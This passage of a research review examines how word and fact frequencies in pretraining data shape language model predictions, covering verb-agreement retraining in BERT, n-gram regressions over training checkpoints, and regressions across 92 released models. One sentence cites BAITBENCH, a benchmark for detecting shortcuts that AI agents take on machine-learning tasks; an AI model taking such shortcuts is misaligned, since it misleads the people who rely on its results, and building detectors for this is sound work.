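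These patterns suggest two different causes. BERT may have seen "combats" too rarely to learn that it is singular, or it may have learned this and still assign a higher probability to "combat" because that form is so common. In ordinary text, a form that is common in absolute terms is usually also common relative to its competitor, so the correlations could not show whether both kinds of frequency mattered or one merely tracked the other.

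Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training data, and put back a controlled number. In one experiment, they kept the singular and plural forms of each verb equally common and trained a new model at each of nine frequencies, from 1 occurrence per form to 10,000. Errors fell steadily as the frequency rose. Since only absolute frequency had changed, it affects the error rate independently of how common one form is relative to the other.

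In the other experiment, they fixed one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the competing form from 1 to 10,000. BERT made more mistakes on the fixed form as the competing form became more common, so relative frequency matters as well as absolute frequency. This implies that removing sentences with "combat" from the training data should improve BERT's use of "combats", even without adding any examples of "combats".

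The team then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from BERT's internal activations whether a verb form was singular or plural. The probes did better on forms that BERT had seen more often, and BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples to learn a form's grammatical number. Changing the competitor's frequency made no clear difference to the probes' accuracy. BERT thus makes mistakes on rare forms largely because it hasn't learned whether they are singular or plural, but a common competitor can cause mistakes even when BERT's activations contain that information.

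Few side effects of the experiment could explain these results. The size of the corpus varied by less than 1%, and the models filled in blanks about equally well overall (59.96% and 59.91% accuracy at the highest and lowest frequencies). But a verb that occurs 10,000 times also occurs in more kinds of sentence than one that occurs ten times, so even this experiment did not separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. The result also does not extend to every kind of word, since Wei and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and others, who found that language models have no better grammatical knowledge of common nouns than of rare ones.

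### Fine-tuning on a competing phrase

A 2026 study combines a similar correlation with an intervention that takes fewer resources. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books", although "gave the library the books" is fine. Linguists have proposed two accounts of how children learn this without being corrected. Under statistical preemption, a child keeps hearing "donate" in the first pattern where the second would also have fit, and concludes that the second is wrong. Under entrenchment, hearing a verb often in any pattern makes new uses of it sound odd.

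*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures how much higher a model's surprisal is for a verb's unusual pattern than for its usual one, in bits per word. (A word's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability, so each extra bit halves the probability.) For 80 verbs of giving and telling, this gap in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences. The gap also correlated at 0.72 with the share of a verb's uses that follow the usual pattern, after controlling for the verb's total frequency, but at only 0.24 with total frequency after controlling for that share.

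They also compared two groups of 20 verbs, matched for overall frequency. Verbs with one dominant alternative pattern had an average gap of 2.36 bits, compared with 0.91 bits for verbs without one. Entrenchment alone would predict similar gaps for the two groups.

All of this is close to circular, because a language model learns to give common patterns a high probability. How common a pattern is should therefore predict the probability the model gives it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression is partly circular and add a test that doesn't involve the model. With total frequency controlled, the share of usual patterns has a correlation of 0.58 with human judgements. This supports preemption as an explanation of human judgements, but doesn't show how changing the training data affects a model.

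To do this, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, by continuing its training on a small amount of new text. Each version of the text had 5,000 sentences, and they repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Change for ten target verbs | Effect on the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Three times as many uses of the usual pattern | +0.73 |
| Both patterns equally common | −0.43 |
| Three times as many uses of the unusual pattern | −0.29 |
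| Ten control verbs, balanced text | +0.03 |

The gap moved in the expected direction each time, and verbs outside the target group did not change. Guo and colleagues see the difference between +0.73 and −0.29 as a sign of preemption, since a model that merely followed frequencies should respond about equally in both directions. They concede that the difference could also arise because the usual pattern already dominated GPT-2's original training text, so one change reinforced what the model had learned and the other worked against it. They also note that fine-tuning shows that a trained model is still sensitive to these frequencies, but not how it acquired its preferences. Wei and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that point because they set the frequencies before training began.

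### Choosing documents by their vocabulary

Researchers have also counted all the words in a test, rather than only single numbers or facts. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, report that performance on a task correlates with how common the words in its test items are. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, object that such studies use finished models, which differ in size and training methods as well as in corpus. They trained their own models on four corpora, using the same recipe for each.

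Their measure is the cross-entropy between the words of a benchmark and those of a corpus:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is word w's share of the benchmark's text and P(w) is its share of the corpus. The value is low when words that are common in the benchmark are also common in the corpus. Across ten benchmarks and three model sizes, corpora with a lower value generally gave higher accuracy. But the corpora also differed in genre and filtering, so Kim and colleagues treat this as an association.

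They then changed the overlap within a single corpus. For each document, they calculated how the cross-entropy with seven target benchmarks would change without it, and discarded the documents that raised it most. They trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the documents or from the unfiltered corpus, with three seeds each. In the web corpus DCLM, accuracy on the target benchmarks rose at every step towards stricter selection, by about 14 points for each bit that cross-entropy fell. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Copied test questions explain little of the rise on the target benchmarks. When they removed documents that shared long strings of words with the tests and repeated the selection, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained.

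This is good evidence that selecting such documents raises these scores, but weaker evidence that word frequencies are the reason, because documents that share a test's vocabulary tend to share its topics and style too. The team's comparison with another method, BETR, gives another reason for doubt. BETR selects documents similar in meaning to the target benchmarks. It lowered the cross-entropy much less, but still did at least as well on those benchmarks in one of the four settings, with the smaller model and DCLM. Kim and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the text to find out how much of the effect depends on the exact words.

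Vocabulary overlap also fails to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar and arithmetic, even though number frequency can predict which multiplications a model gets right.

### Correlations that nobody has tested by changing the data

Frequency also correlates with how a model stores facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. A transformer gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" through many nonlinear steps, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates those steps for almost every subject. The formula is o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the model's internal representation of the subject and o is its representation of the answer. The team tests the formula by using it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model answers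 "guitar". The causality score is the share of such edits that succeed.

Across 24 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer occur together in the corpus. The score's name can mislead because it refers to editing the model's activations. Merullo and colleagues did not change any training data. In Ai2's 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, relations whose pairs occurred together more than about 1,000 times on average nearly always scored above 0.9, even early in training, so the length of training can't explain the pattern. But countries occur with their capitals more often than stars occur with their constellations at every stage of training, so any other difference between the two relations could explain it.

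Stars are also an exception to the link between linearity and accuracy. OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time, although the causality score was only 44% and a star and its constellation appeared together an average of 21 times. A model can evidently recall facts well without representing them linearly, but Merullo and colleagues do not settle how.

They also ran the prediction backwards, using measurements like the causality score to estimate how often an answer occurs in the corpus. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual count, even though the representations have no effect on the counts. The team suggests that developers could add text to bring a relation above its threshold, which would directly test whether frequency affects the representations.

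Frequency can also look like a much weaker predictor than it does in these studies. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's preference for the correct answer to a question grew between 83 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens of training. The answer's frequency predicted this growth better than any other feature in their regression, with rarer answers gaining more. But it explained only about 2.1% of the variance that the other features left unexplained (a partial R² of about 0.021).

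This doesn't contradict Kandpal and colleagues. The model had probably made most of its gains on common answers before the first measurement, and the counts came from a sample of 25.7 billion tokens and missed paraphrases. Individual questions are also much harder to predict than averages. If four equal-sized groups of questions, from rare to common, had accuracies of 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%, a graph of the averages would be a straight line, but a question's group would account for only about 5% of the variance in whether the model answers it correctly.

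Su and colleagues mainly studied another feature, which was how much the probability of a question and its answer varied between eight models, each trained on web pages from a different year. By the end of training, accuracy was 7.3 points higher on the questions that varied most than on those that varied least. Controlling for how improbable the text was on average reduced the difference to 3.7 points, and adding two further measures of difficulty reduced it to 1.4. The team also ran a small experiment with artificial data. They kept all the counts fixed and changed only the period in which the evidence for each answer appeared, and the variation between models rose in all five runs. This result supports the measure, but it does not show whether changing the data in this way would make a model more accurate.

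The clearest case of a frequency effect that held up when researchers changed the frequencies is verb agreement in BERT, for frequencies between 1 and 10,000. Deleting the relevant documents lowered accuracy on factual recall, but it changed much more than how often a fact appeared. None of these studies tested arithmetic by changing the training data, although this line of research began with arithmetic. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues called for interventions during training. One such experiment would add sentences that contain 23 until it is as common as 24, retrain the model, and check whether the 20-point gap closes.

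## Regressions that account for most of a model's word predictions

The probability that a model gives to each word of an ordinary sentence is much easier to predict from counts than whether it answers a question correctly, which Razeghi, Kandpal and their colleagues studied. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that three predictors account for up to 98% of the variance in the logarithms of these probabilities. The 98% comes from a very early stage of training, and the regression fits about as well with counts from a corpus that the model never saw, so the result doesn't show that corpus statistics explain almost everything a language model does.

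### Counting n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. To estimate a word's 5-gram probability, a program counts how often the word follows the four words before it, and divides by how often those four words occur at all:

p(England | the biggest city in) = count("the biggest city in England") / count("the biggest city in")

Suppose the four words occur 2,000 times in a corpus and "England" comes next 50 times. The probability is then 0.025. A word's unigram probability doesn't depend on the context. It is the word's frequency, or its share of all the words in the corpus.

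*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates the limits of n-gram models with the phrase "London is the biggest city in". A 3-gram model predicts the next word from only "city in". A 5-gram model uses "the biggest city in", so it gives "England" the same probability whether the sentence began with London or Paris. Longer sequences would include the city's name, but most long sequences never occur even in a huge corpus.

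Many five-word sequences are missing too. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen handle these with a method called Stupid Backoff. If "the biggest city in Wales" never occurs, the program drops the first word, looks up "biggest city in Wales", and multiplies the result by 0.4. It keeps dropping words, multiplying by 0.4 each time, until it finds a sequence that does occur or only the frequency of "Wales" is left. The results don't add up to 1 across the vocabulary, so they aren't true probabilities, but with very large corpora they work about as well as more careful estimates.

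### Three predictors and 1,418 checkpoints

The team analysed 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models. The first group was the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. The second was a set of GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText. The team trained the third group themselves to compare architectures. It included a Pythia transformer, a state-space model (Mamba) and a recurrent network (RWKV), each with 130 to 169 million parameters. They used the same six seeds for each architecture, and models with the same seed were trained on the same OpenWebText passages at the same steps. Training for this group stopped after 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

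The test words came from web sentences that occur in neither training corpus. The team chose one word from each sentence, always the fifth or later. They kept only words that are a single token for every model, and only sentences with no capital letters after the first word. These filters make the models easier to compare, but they exclude many rare words and all names of people and places. The regression therefore leaves out answers like "Florence", which Kandpal and colleagues used to study factual recall.

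For each checkpoint, the team fitted

log p_M = a log p₁ + b log p₅ + c s + constant

where p_M is the model's probability for the word, p₁ is the word's frequency, p₅ is its 5-gram probability and s is its similarity to the context. To measure similarity, they used fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. They compared the test word's list with the average for the words before it. They fitted each regression to 77,999 words and checked it on 39,474 others, where R² was almost the same, so overfitting isn't a concern.

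The coefficients a and b need some care, because a word's 5-gram probability already reflects its frequency. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits 2-gram and 3-gram log-probabilities into the word's log-frequency and what the context adds. Doing the same here gives log p₅ = log p₁ + k, where k is positive if the four preceding words make the test word more likely than usual. The regression then becomes

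log p_M = (a + b) log p₁ + b k + c s + constant

So b measures how far the model uses the four preceding words, and a is any extra weight on frequency. A model that copied the 5-gram probabilities exactly would have a = 0 and b = 1, although it would still favour common words. (The team put all the variables on a standard scale before fitting, which changes the size of the coefficients but not this relationship.)

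### Three phases of training

The coefficients went through the same three phases in every model.

| | Word frequency (a) | 5-gram probability (b) | Similarity (c) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Rises steeply from about zero | Dips slightly below zero | Rises | Climbs to 0.86–0.98 |
| Phase 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | May dip briefly | Falls sharply |
| Phase 3 | Settles above zero | Settles | Stays positive | Settles in smaller models, lower in the largest |

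We would expect the first phase in any system that learns to predict words. A model that can't yet use the context has to give a word the same probability everywhere. If that probability is q(w), the model's average loss is −Σ p₁(w) log q(w), which is lowest when q equals the word frequencies p₁. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already found that both LSTMs and transformers first match word frequencies and then 2-gram probabilities, and suggested that this may follow from the task itself.

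Models need more training to learn to use longer contexts, partly because any particular long sequence is rare. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much context a model needs to predict a token nearly as well as it can with the full text. Models learn to predict tokens that need more context later in training, and the trend continues beyond 256 tokens of context. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the order experimentally with artificial languages. Facts that a model could learn only from deeper statistical patterns took more than four times as long to appear as otherwise identical facts with simpler evidence.

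In larger models, a falls further and b rises higher, so these models make more use of the preceding words. But a stays positive in all of them, and Michaelov, Levy and Bergen conclude that even mature models give common words more probability than their 5-grams justify. The positive a may instead reflect noise in the 5-gram estimates rather than a bias in the models. If a four-word context occurs only twice in the corpus, its 5-gram probabilities are very unreliable, and a good forecaster would move them towards each word's overall frequency.

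### The best fit comes before the model can write

R² is highest when the model's predictions follow word frequency most closely. In the Pythia models, this happens in the first 1% of training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that these models most resemble 2-gram and 3-gram models at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and that they follow word frequency most closely before then.

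Models at this stage can do very little. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times with different seeds and had the checkpoints continue short pieces of text. At step 100, 99.8% of the output was "the", commas and full stops. The models' predictions were closest to word frequencies at around step 1,000, when 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By step 1 million, the models could write several coherent sentences in a row.

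As training goes on, R² falls most in the largest Pythia models, though it never drops below 0.5. By then these models have begun to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks of grammar, science questions and common sense. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen note in a poster on the study that benchmark scores mostly rise after a model has learned 5-grams. They think the largest models' predictions come to depend on more complex cues.

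If so, much of what people mean by a capability may lie in the variance that the regression doesn't explain. The timing is weak evidence for this, since many things change during training. The unexplained variance probably isn't mostly noise that differs from run to run. If the three predictors accounted for half the variance and such noise made up the rest, two runs of the same model would have a correlation of only 0.5. The five runs that Chang and colleagues trained had correlations above 0.95 from step 1,000 on. The runs were least alike as they approached the 5-gram stage, then became steadily more alike while their resemblance to 5-grams declined.

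Picozzi found something similar by measuring how much the next-word predictions of ten models, with different architectures and training data, differed between pairs of contexts. The models ranked these pairs in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.88, and at least 98% of this agreement remained after controlling for the best n-gram predictor. So most of what n-grams miss is probably systematic, and separately trained models learn much of it in common. It could include grammar, facts and reasoning, but also long memorised passages.

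Even a very high R² wouldn't show that the regression had captured a capability. In the sentence "A crate holds 24 bottles, so 18 crates hold 432," only the last number requires multiplication. R² averages over tens of thousands of words, and nearly all of them, like "holds" and "so", require no multiplication. R² would hardly change if the model got every product wrong, whereas a multiplication test scores only the products.

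N-grams may still matter to capabilities indirectly. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen cite research on attention heads (components of a transformer that move information between positions) that detect a repeated sequence in the prompt and continue it. These heads seem to help models learn from examples in a prompt, and they form only after a model has learned the n-grams of its training data. Nobody knows whether a model could acquire the same abilities without learning n-grams first.

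### What the similarity measure stands for

One of the team's two similarity measures has a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with word frequency, so the measure and frequency share nearly half their variance. The team suspects that fastText represents rare words poorly, which makes them look less similar to their context than they are. The measure's correlation with the models' predictions also peaks at about the same time as frequency's does, as it would if the measure mostly reflected frequency.

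The other measure uses word lists that fastText learned from Wikipedia, and its correlation with frequency is only 0.34 to 0.35. Once the regression includes frequency and 5-gram probability, the two measures behave similarly and both keep a positive coefficient, so similarity seems to add something beyond those two predictors. With 78,000 words, collinearity reduces the estimate's precision only slightly.

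The coefficient is harder to interpret. Similarity is the only one of the three predictors that uses words more than four places back, so it would pick up any use the model makes of the wider context, even if the model didn't rely on similarity of meaning.

### Counts from the wrong corpus

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen also fitted each regression with n-gram counts from the other corpus, using OpenWebText counts for the Pythia models and Pile counts for the rest. The coefficients and R² changed little, which they take as a sign that their results are robust. But because counts from the two corpora are nearly interchangeable, the regressions can't show that the Pile in particular shaped Pythia's predictions. Kandpal and colleagues' document counts have the same limitation for the same reason.

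Suppose a model reproduced the log-frequencies in the Pile exactly, and those in OpenWebText had a correlation of 0.98 with them. A regression on the OpenWebText log-frequencies would have an R² of 0.98² ≈ 0.96, even though the model had learned everything from the Pile. A good fit with a corpus the model wasn't trained on is therefore not evidence that the training data had no effect. But it suggests that the regression mainly captures regularities of English that both corpora share, such as how common "the" is and how often it follows "of".

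To connect the predictions to one corpus, a researcher would have to look at where the corpora differ. The Pile includes abstracts of medical papers, for example, so "patients" is probably more common there than in OpenWebText. The researcher could choose a few thousand such words and check whether models trained on the Pile give them higher probabilities than similar models trained on OpenWebText. General web sentences, such as those in the team's test set, are poorly suited to finding these differences.

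Corpora differ enough to matter for some purposes. Michaelov and Levy counted n-grams in six corpora and compared the counts with how long 470 people looked at each word while reading. C4's counts matched the reading times better than its size would suggest, perhaps because the other corpora contain more text that developers selected for quality. But the study measured human readers, so it doesn't show that a model trained on C4 would make different predictions.

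Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained 18 models in parallel. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities from any two of them had a correlation of at least 0.93, even if the models differed in both architecture and seed. The team suggests that next-word prediction may be the main reason all models go through the same phases. But all 18 learned from OpenWebText, so their agreement could come from the shared corpus as easily as from the shared task. The same phases also appeared in the models trained on the Pile, which supports the team's explanation of the phases but doesn't show why the 18 models agree so closely on individual words.

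The team acknowledges that it studied only three architectures, and that its Mamba and RWKV models were small and had little training. It also notes that models may use sequences longer than five words, and that fastText gives a word the same representation in every sentence.

### Parts of a network that track short sequences

Researchers have also looked for n-gram statistics inside models. If a model computes these statistics, the regression is less likely to fit well only because the model's outputs resemble the counts.

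*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. A neuron here is a single unit that is either active or inactive for a given token. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that respond almost exclusively to one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. The paper used the weights to work out which next tokens each neuron makes more likely. For example, a neuron that responds to "weather" makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely. Other neurons respond to specific pairs and triples of tokens, and larger models have more of these specialised neurons.

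Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for a small set of parameters that would predict 2-gram probabilities with nearly all the others set to zero. They found a set with only 0.17% of the parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the model's internal representations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the 2-gram probabilities, compared with 0.63 for the full model. When they removed this set from the full model, the model could only repeat a single common token. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

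The removal shows that the model needs these parameters, but the high correlation is less informative because the search looks for any set of parameters that predicts 2-grams and can find one even in a network that has learned very little. When Chang and Bergen kept only the trained token representations and made the other parameters random, the search still found a set with a correlation of 0.99. They don't claim that the full model makes a 2-gram prediction as an intermediate step. They also ran the search on OSCAR, a corpus of web text, rather than on the Pile, so this evidence doesn't link the 2-grams to Pythia's training data.

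*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) adds that a transformer's ability to represent n-gram statistics doesn't mean it relies on them. When trained on text generated from n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities, transformers learned those probabilities less well than simple counting methods did. Wei and colleagues' experiment with 60 verbs is better evidence that counts affect predictions, because they changed the counts and retrained BERT. However, they varied only the frequency of single words, not of longer sequences.

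### Choosing the rule after seeing the prediction

The regression uses one formula for all words. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) allows a different n-gram rule for each prediction. A rule takes up to seven of the preceding tokens, and keeps each one, ignores it or replaces it with a wildcard. In a children's story that continued "Roxy loved to", for example, one rule matches a full stop, any token, and then "loved to". In the training data, the most common next word after this pattern is "play", which was also the model's top prediction.

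There are 378 such rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the two had the same most likely token. They did 79% of the time for a model trained on simple children's stories and 68% of the time for one trained on Wikipedia.

These figures come from choosing the rule for each word after seeing the model's output. Nguyen also tested a single fixed rule, which always uses the longest preceding sequence, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training data. It agreed with the model 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. The gap between 44% and 68% on Wikipedia comes from picking the best of many rules for each word. Some of the extra matches are probably luck. However, as Nguyen added rules, the best rule's full set of probabilities also came closer to the model's, which lucky matches on the top token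 wouldn't produce.

Nguyen calls the rules descriptive rather than explanatory, because an explanation would predict in advance which rule applies to a given context. Nguyen also trained the story model five times, with the data in a different order each time, and found that a rule usually fits well when the five models agree closely, even if the context is rare. A researcher could use this agreement to tell whether some rule is likely to match a prediction, but not to tell which rule it would be.

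Nguyen's method shows more specifically than the regression which training sequences resemble a given prediction, but it doesn't test whether deleting those sequences would change the prediction. Nguyen also doubts that rules about literal tokens could explain how a model writes a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request, and suggests that rules about categories of words might explain more.

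## Regressions across many released models

Researchers can compare models that other people have already trained to study why one outscores another on the same test, which counting words in one corpus can't show. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of 92 models and predicted their benchmark scores from their size, design and training data. Their predictions had 3 to 28% less error than predictions from size and amount of training text alone. They also drew conclusions about how much code a corpus should contain, which are claims about the effect of changing the data.

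### A table with 92 rows

All 92 are transformer base models released between 2019 and 2024, with up to 110 billion parameters. The team used papers and documentation to record details of each model's architecture, its number of training tokens, and the percentages of its training corpus that came from web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

Many developers do not publish these percentages, so the team had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt, and a second language model sorted the texts into the same categories. They checked this method on models with public corpora. The proportion of web text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the proportion in the corpus, compared with 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. These correlations are less reliable than they appear, because the models in the check were trained on only three different corpora.

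The team made the predictions with decision trees. A tree might first separate models with more than 7 billion parameters from the rest, then split each group by the percentage of code in the training data, and predict the average score within each final group. The software, XGBoost, adds together up to 100 small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The combined trees can represent a feature that helps up to a point and then does harm, but they can't extrapolate to models larger than any in the table.

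The team tested the predictions by three-fold cross-validation. They divided the models into three groups, fitted the trees to two groups, predicted the scores of the third, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. They started with two features, parameter count and number of training tokens, then repeatedly added whichever other feature reduced the average error most. They stopped when further additions made almost no difference.

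| Benchmark | Error when guessing the median | Error with parameters and tokens | Error with added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (percentage points of accuracy) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| MathQA (Brier score × 100) | 7.57 | 2.83 | 2.75 |

Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. For this benchmark, the added features were the percentage of code and whether the two main parts of each layer run in parallel or one after the other. MathQA consists of multiple-choice mathematics problems. Many small models can't do them, so the team used the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities a model gives the answers. Adding the percentage of books and the number of attention heads reduced the regression's error by only 3%.

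The larger set of features gave lower errors on all 12 benchmarks, but the procedure made this very likely, since a feature was added only if it reduced the error. The team appears to have chosen the features using the same models it used to calculate the final errors. With dozens of candidate features and only 92 models, some features will reduce the error by chance.

The team repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds and got p-values as low as 3 × 10⁻²², but each run refitted the trees to the same 92 models. The low p-values therefore show that the improvement doesn't depend on how the software divided these models. They don't show whether the same features would improve predictions for new models.

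### How much code?

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to measure each feature's effect on the predictions. A higher percentage of code raised the predicted score on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, but lowered the predicted scores on Lambada and on three tests of science questions and common sense. The gains on HumanEval and the losses on the language tests both appeared above about 20 to 25% code, and the team suggests 15 to 25% to balance the two. For the language tests alone, they estimate that around 8% is best.

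The recommended range therefore depends on how much a developer values programming. It also doesn't specify what the code should replace. A developer can go from 10% to 20% code by dropping web pages or by dropping books, and these changes could have different effects on Lambada. The only percentage in the Lambada predictor is that of code, so the predictor would forecast the same score either way.

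Models trained on a lot of code differ from the others in many other ways. Several were built for programming, such as PolyCoder and most of the 11 models in Salesforce's CodeGen series. Their developers presumably chose the rest of the data and the training method with programming in mind, and either choice could have lowered the scores on language tests. Five small models in the table come closer to a controlled comparison, because the team trained them itself on data that ranged from 0 to 100% code. The other 87 came from developers who chose the size, data and training recipe together.

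The type of layer normalisation, the way a network rescales its internal activations, shows how a feature can stand in for a whole recipe. The procedure selected it for five benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. There is no obvious reason why rescaling activations would make a model more truthful, but a simplified form of layer normalisation called RMSNorm is common in recent models, which also tend to have more carefully filtered data. The trees can therefore use RMSNorm as a sign of a recent recipe even if it has no effect of its own.

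Missing percentages can also predict scores. When a model is missing a value, XGBoost sends it down whichever branch of the tree best fit the other models missing that value. If companies with large budgets tend to keep their corpora secret and also make better models, a missing percentage for code would predict a high score, even though withholding the percentage does not improve a model.

Some of the features are measurements of the finished model. The paper's abstract mentions a negative impact of web data on truthfulness, but the web feature in the TruthfulQA predictor is the proportion of web-like text in the model's output. That output and the TruthfulQA score are both effects of training. A researcher could change the output by sampling more cautiously without changing the score, which depends on the probabilities of fixed answers. The output may still be a good proxy for the corpus,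 as the correlation of 0.92 suggests, but the evidence about web data then depends on how closely the output matches the corpus.

Models that wrote more question words did better on the science questions in ARC Challenge. Liu and colleagues take these words as a sign that the training corpus contained questions and answers. That is plausible, since models known for their synthetic training data wrote more question words. But adding question words to a corpus would not necessarily add questions with good answers.

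### Relatives on both sides of the split

Cross-validation is supposed to show how well a predictor does on models it hasn't seen. However, 17 of the 92 models belong to the Pythia family, and most of these come in pairs of the same size, one for each version of the Pile. If the software divides the models at random, a paired model in the test set has its counterpart in the fitting data about two times out of three, and almost always has at least one other Pythia model there.

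*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, describes this kind of leakage, in which samples from the same source appear on both sides of a split. It cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found that this was one of the most common kinds of leakage in the fields they examined.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose that, after allowing for size, average scores vary between families with a standard deviation of 10 points, and scores within a family vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each family has a different percentage of code in its training data, which has no effect on scores. If the fitting data include four relatives of a test model, a tree can match the model to them by percentage of code and predict their average score, with a typical error of about 2.2 points. For a model from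 a new family, the tree would use the family with the closest percentage of code, and its typical error would be about 14 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing the overall average.

The percentage of code predicts very well within known families but makes predictions worse outside them. Liu and colleagues do not describe keeping families together in their cross-validation, so their reported errors may understate the errors on models from new developers. This affects both sets of features, because the number of training tokens can also identify a family. For instance, all the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The advantage of the larger feature set could therefore shrink or grow in a test that held out whole families, which would require training no new language models.

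### New training runs and a check for publication bias

To test two of their findings, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of data from Dolma, a public corpus, and kept all other settings the same. Each run stopped at 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through its planned learning-rate schedule. Models this small get few answers right, so the team mainly compared their loss on the correct answers, where lower is better.

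| Code in the mixture | HumanEval loss | Lambada loss | Winogrande loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 |
| 30% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.967 |

More code clearly helped with programming, and most of the gain came between 10% and 20% code. Losses on the language tests were lowest at 10%, as the regression predicted. But the differences are small, and on Winogrande, a test of common sense, the model with 20% code did worse than the one with 30%. With only one run per mixture, such differences could be due to chance. The runs also can't show that 8% is best for language, because none used less than 10% code.

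The other experiment varied the percentage of web text. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.86% with 30% web text to 28.40% with 50% and 28.03% with 90%, a total drop of about seven of the test's 817 questions. On the team's other measure, which compares the probabilities of the best true and false answers, the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%. Liu and colleagues report this as the one exception to results that largely agreed with their predictions.

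Because only the mixture changed, these runs support the claim that models of this size, at this early stage of training, program better with 20% code in the corpus than with 10%. They provide little evidence about whether the same percentages would suit a model with 70 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens.

Liu and colleagues also considered publication bias. Developers are more likely to release a model that does well, so poor designs may be missing from the table, and the team accepts that it can't correct for those. It did check whether noisy estimates tended to show larger effects than precise ones, which would mean that some of the large effects were probably due to chance. The team estimated the advantage of each architectural choice on about six benchmarks, controlling for parameters and tokens, and then estimated what that advantage would be without noise. RMSNorm kept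 an advantage of 2.3 percentage points, and rotary position embeddings, a common way of representing word order, kept 1.5.

The correction covers architecture but not the make-up of the corpus, so it doesn't test the findings about code or web text. It also doesn't show whether RMSNorm itself helps or is only a sign of a recent recipe.

Liu and colleagues state that their analysis is observational and that causal claims require experiments. Their wording also became more cautious between versions of the paper, changing from "how training decisions jointly impact" performance to which decisions are "associated with" it.

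### Training on the test task

Newer models score higher, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found a reason that no table of published features would show. Starting in late 2023, some developers added instructions and questions with answers to their pretraining data, or chose their data by its effect on benchmark scores. This trains the models on the kind of task in the test, even if the data doesn't include the test itself.

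The team compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has mathematics problems that take several steps. They estimated each model's training computation C as 6 × parameters × tokens, and fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than chance until log C reaches the threshold c. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models with the same amount of computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. R² was above 0.9 on both benchmarks.

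Better architectures or cleaner data could explain the newer models' higher scores. To test this, the team gave every model the same additional training before the test. The models trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones much less, so the difference between them became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

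In a second experiment, which used only older models, some copies received the additional training. The gap between trained and untrained copies resembled the original gap between newer and older models. Training both sets of copies further then removed this gap.

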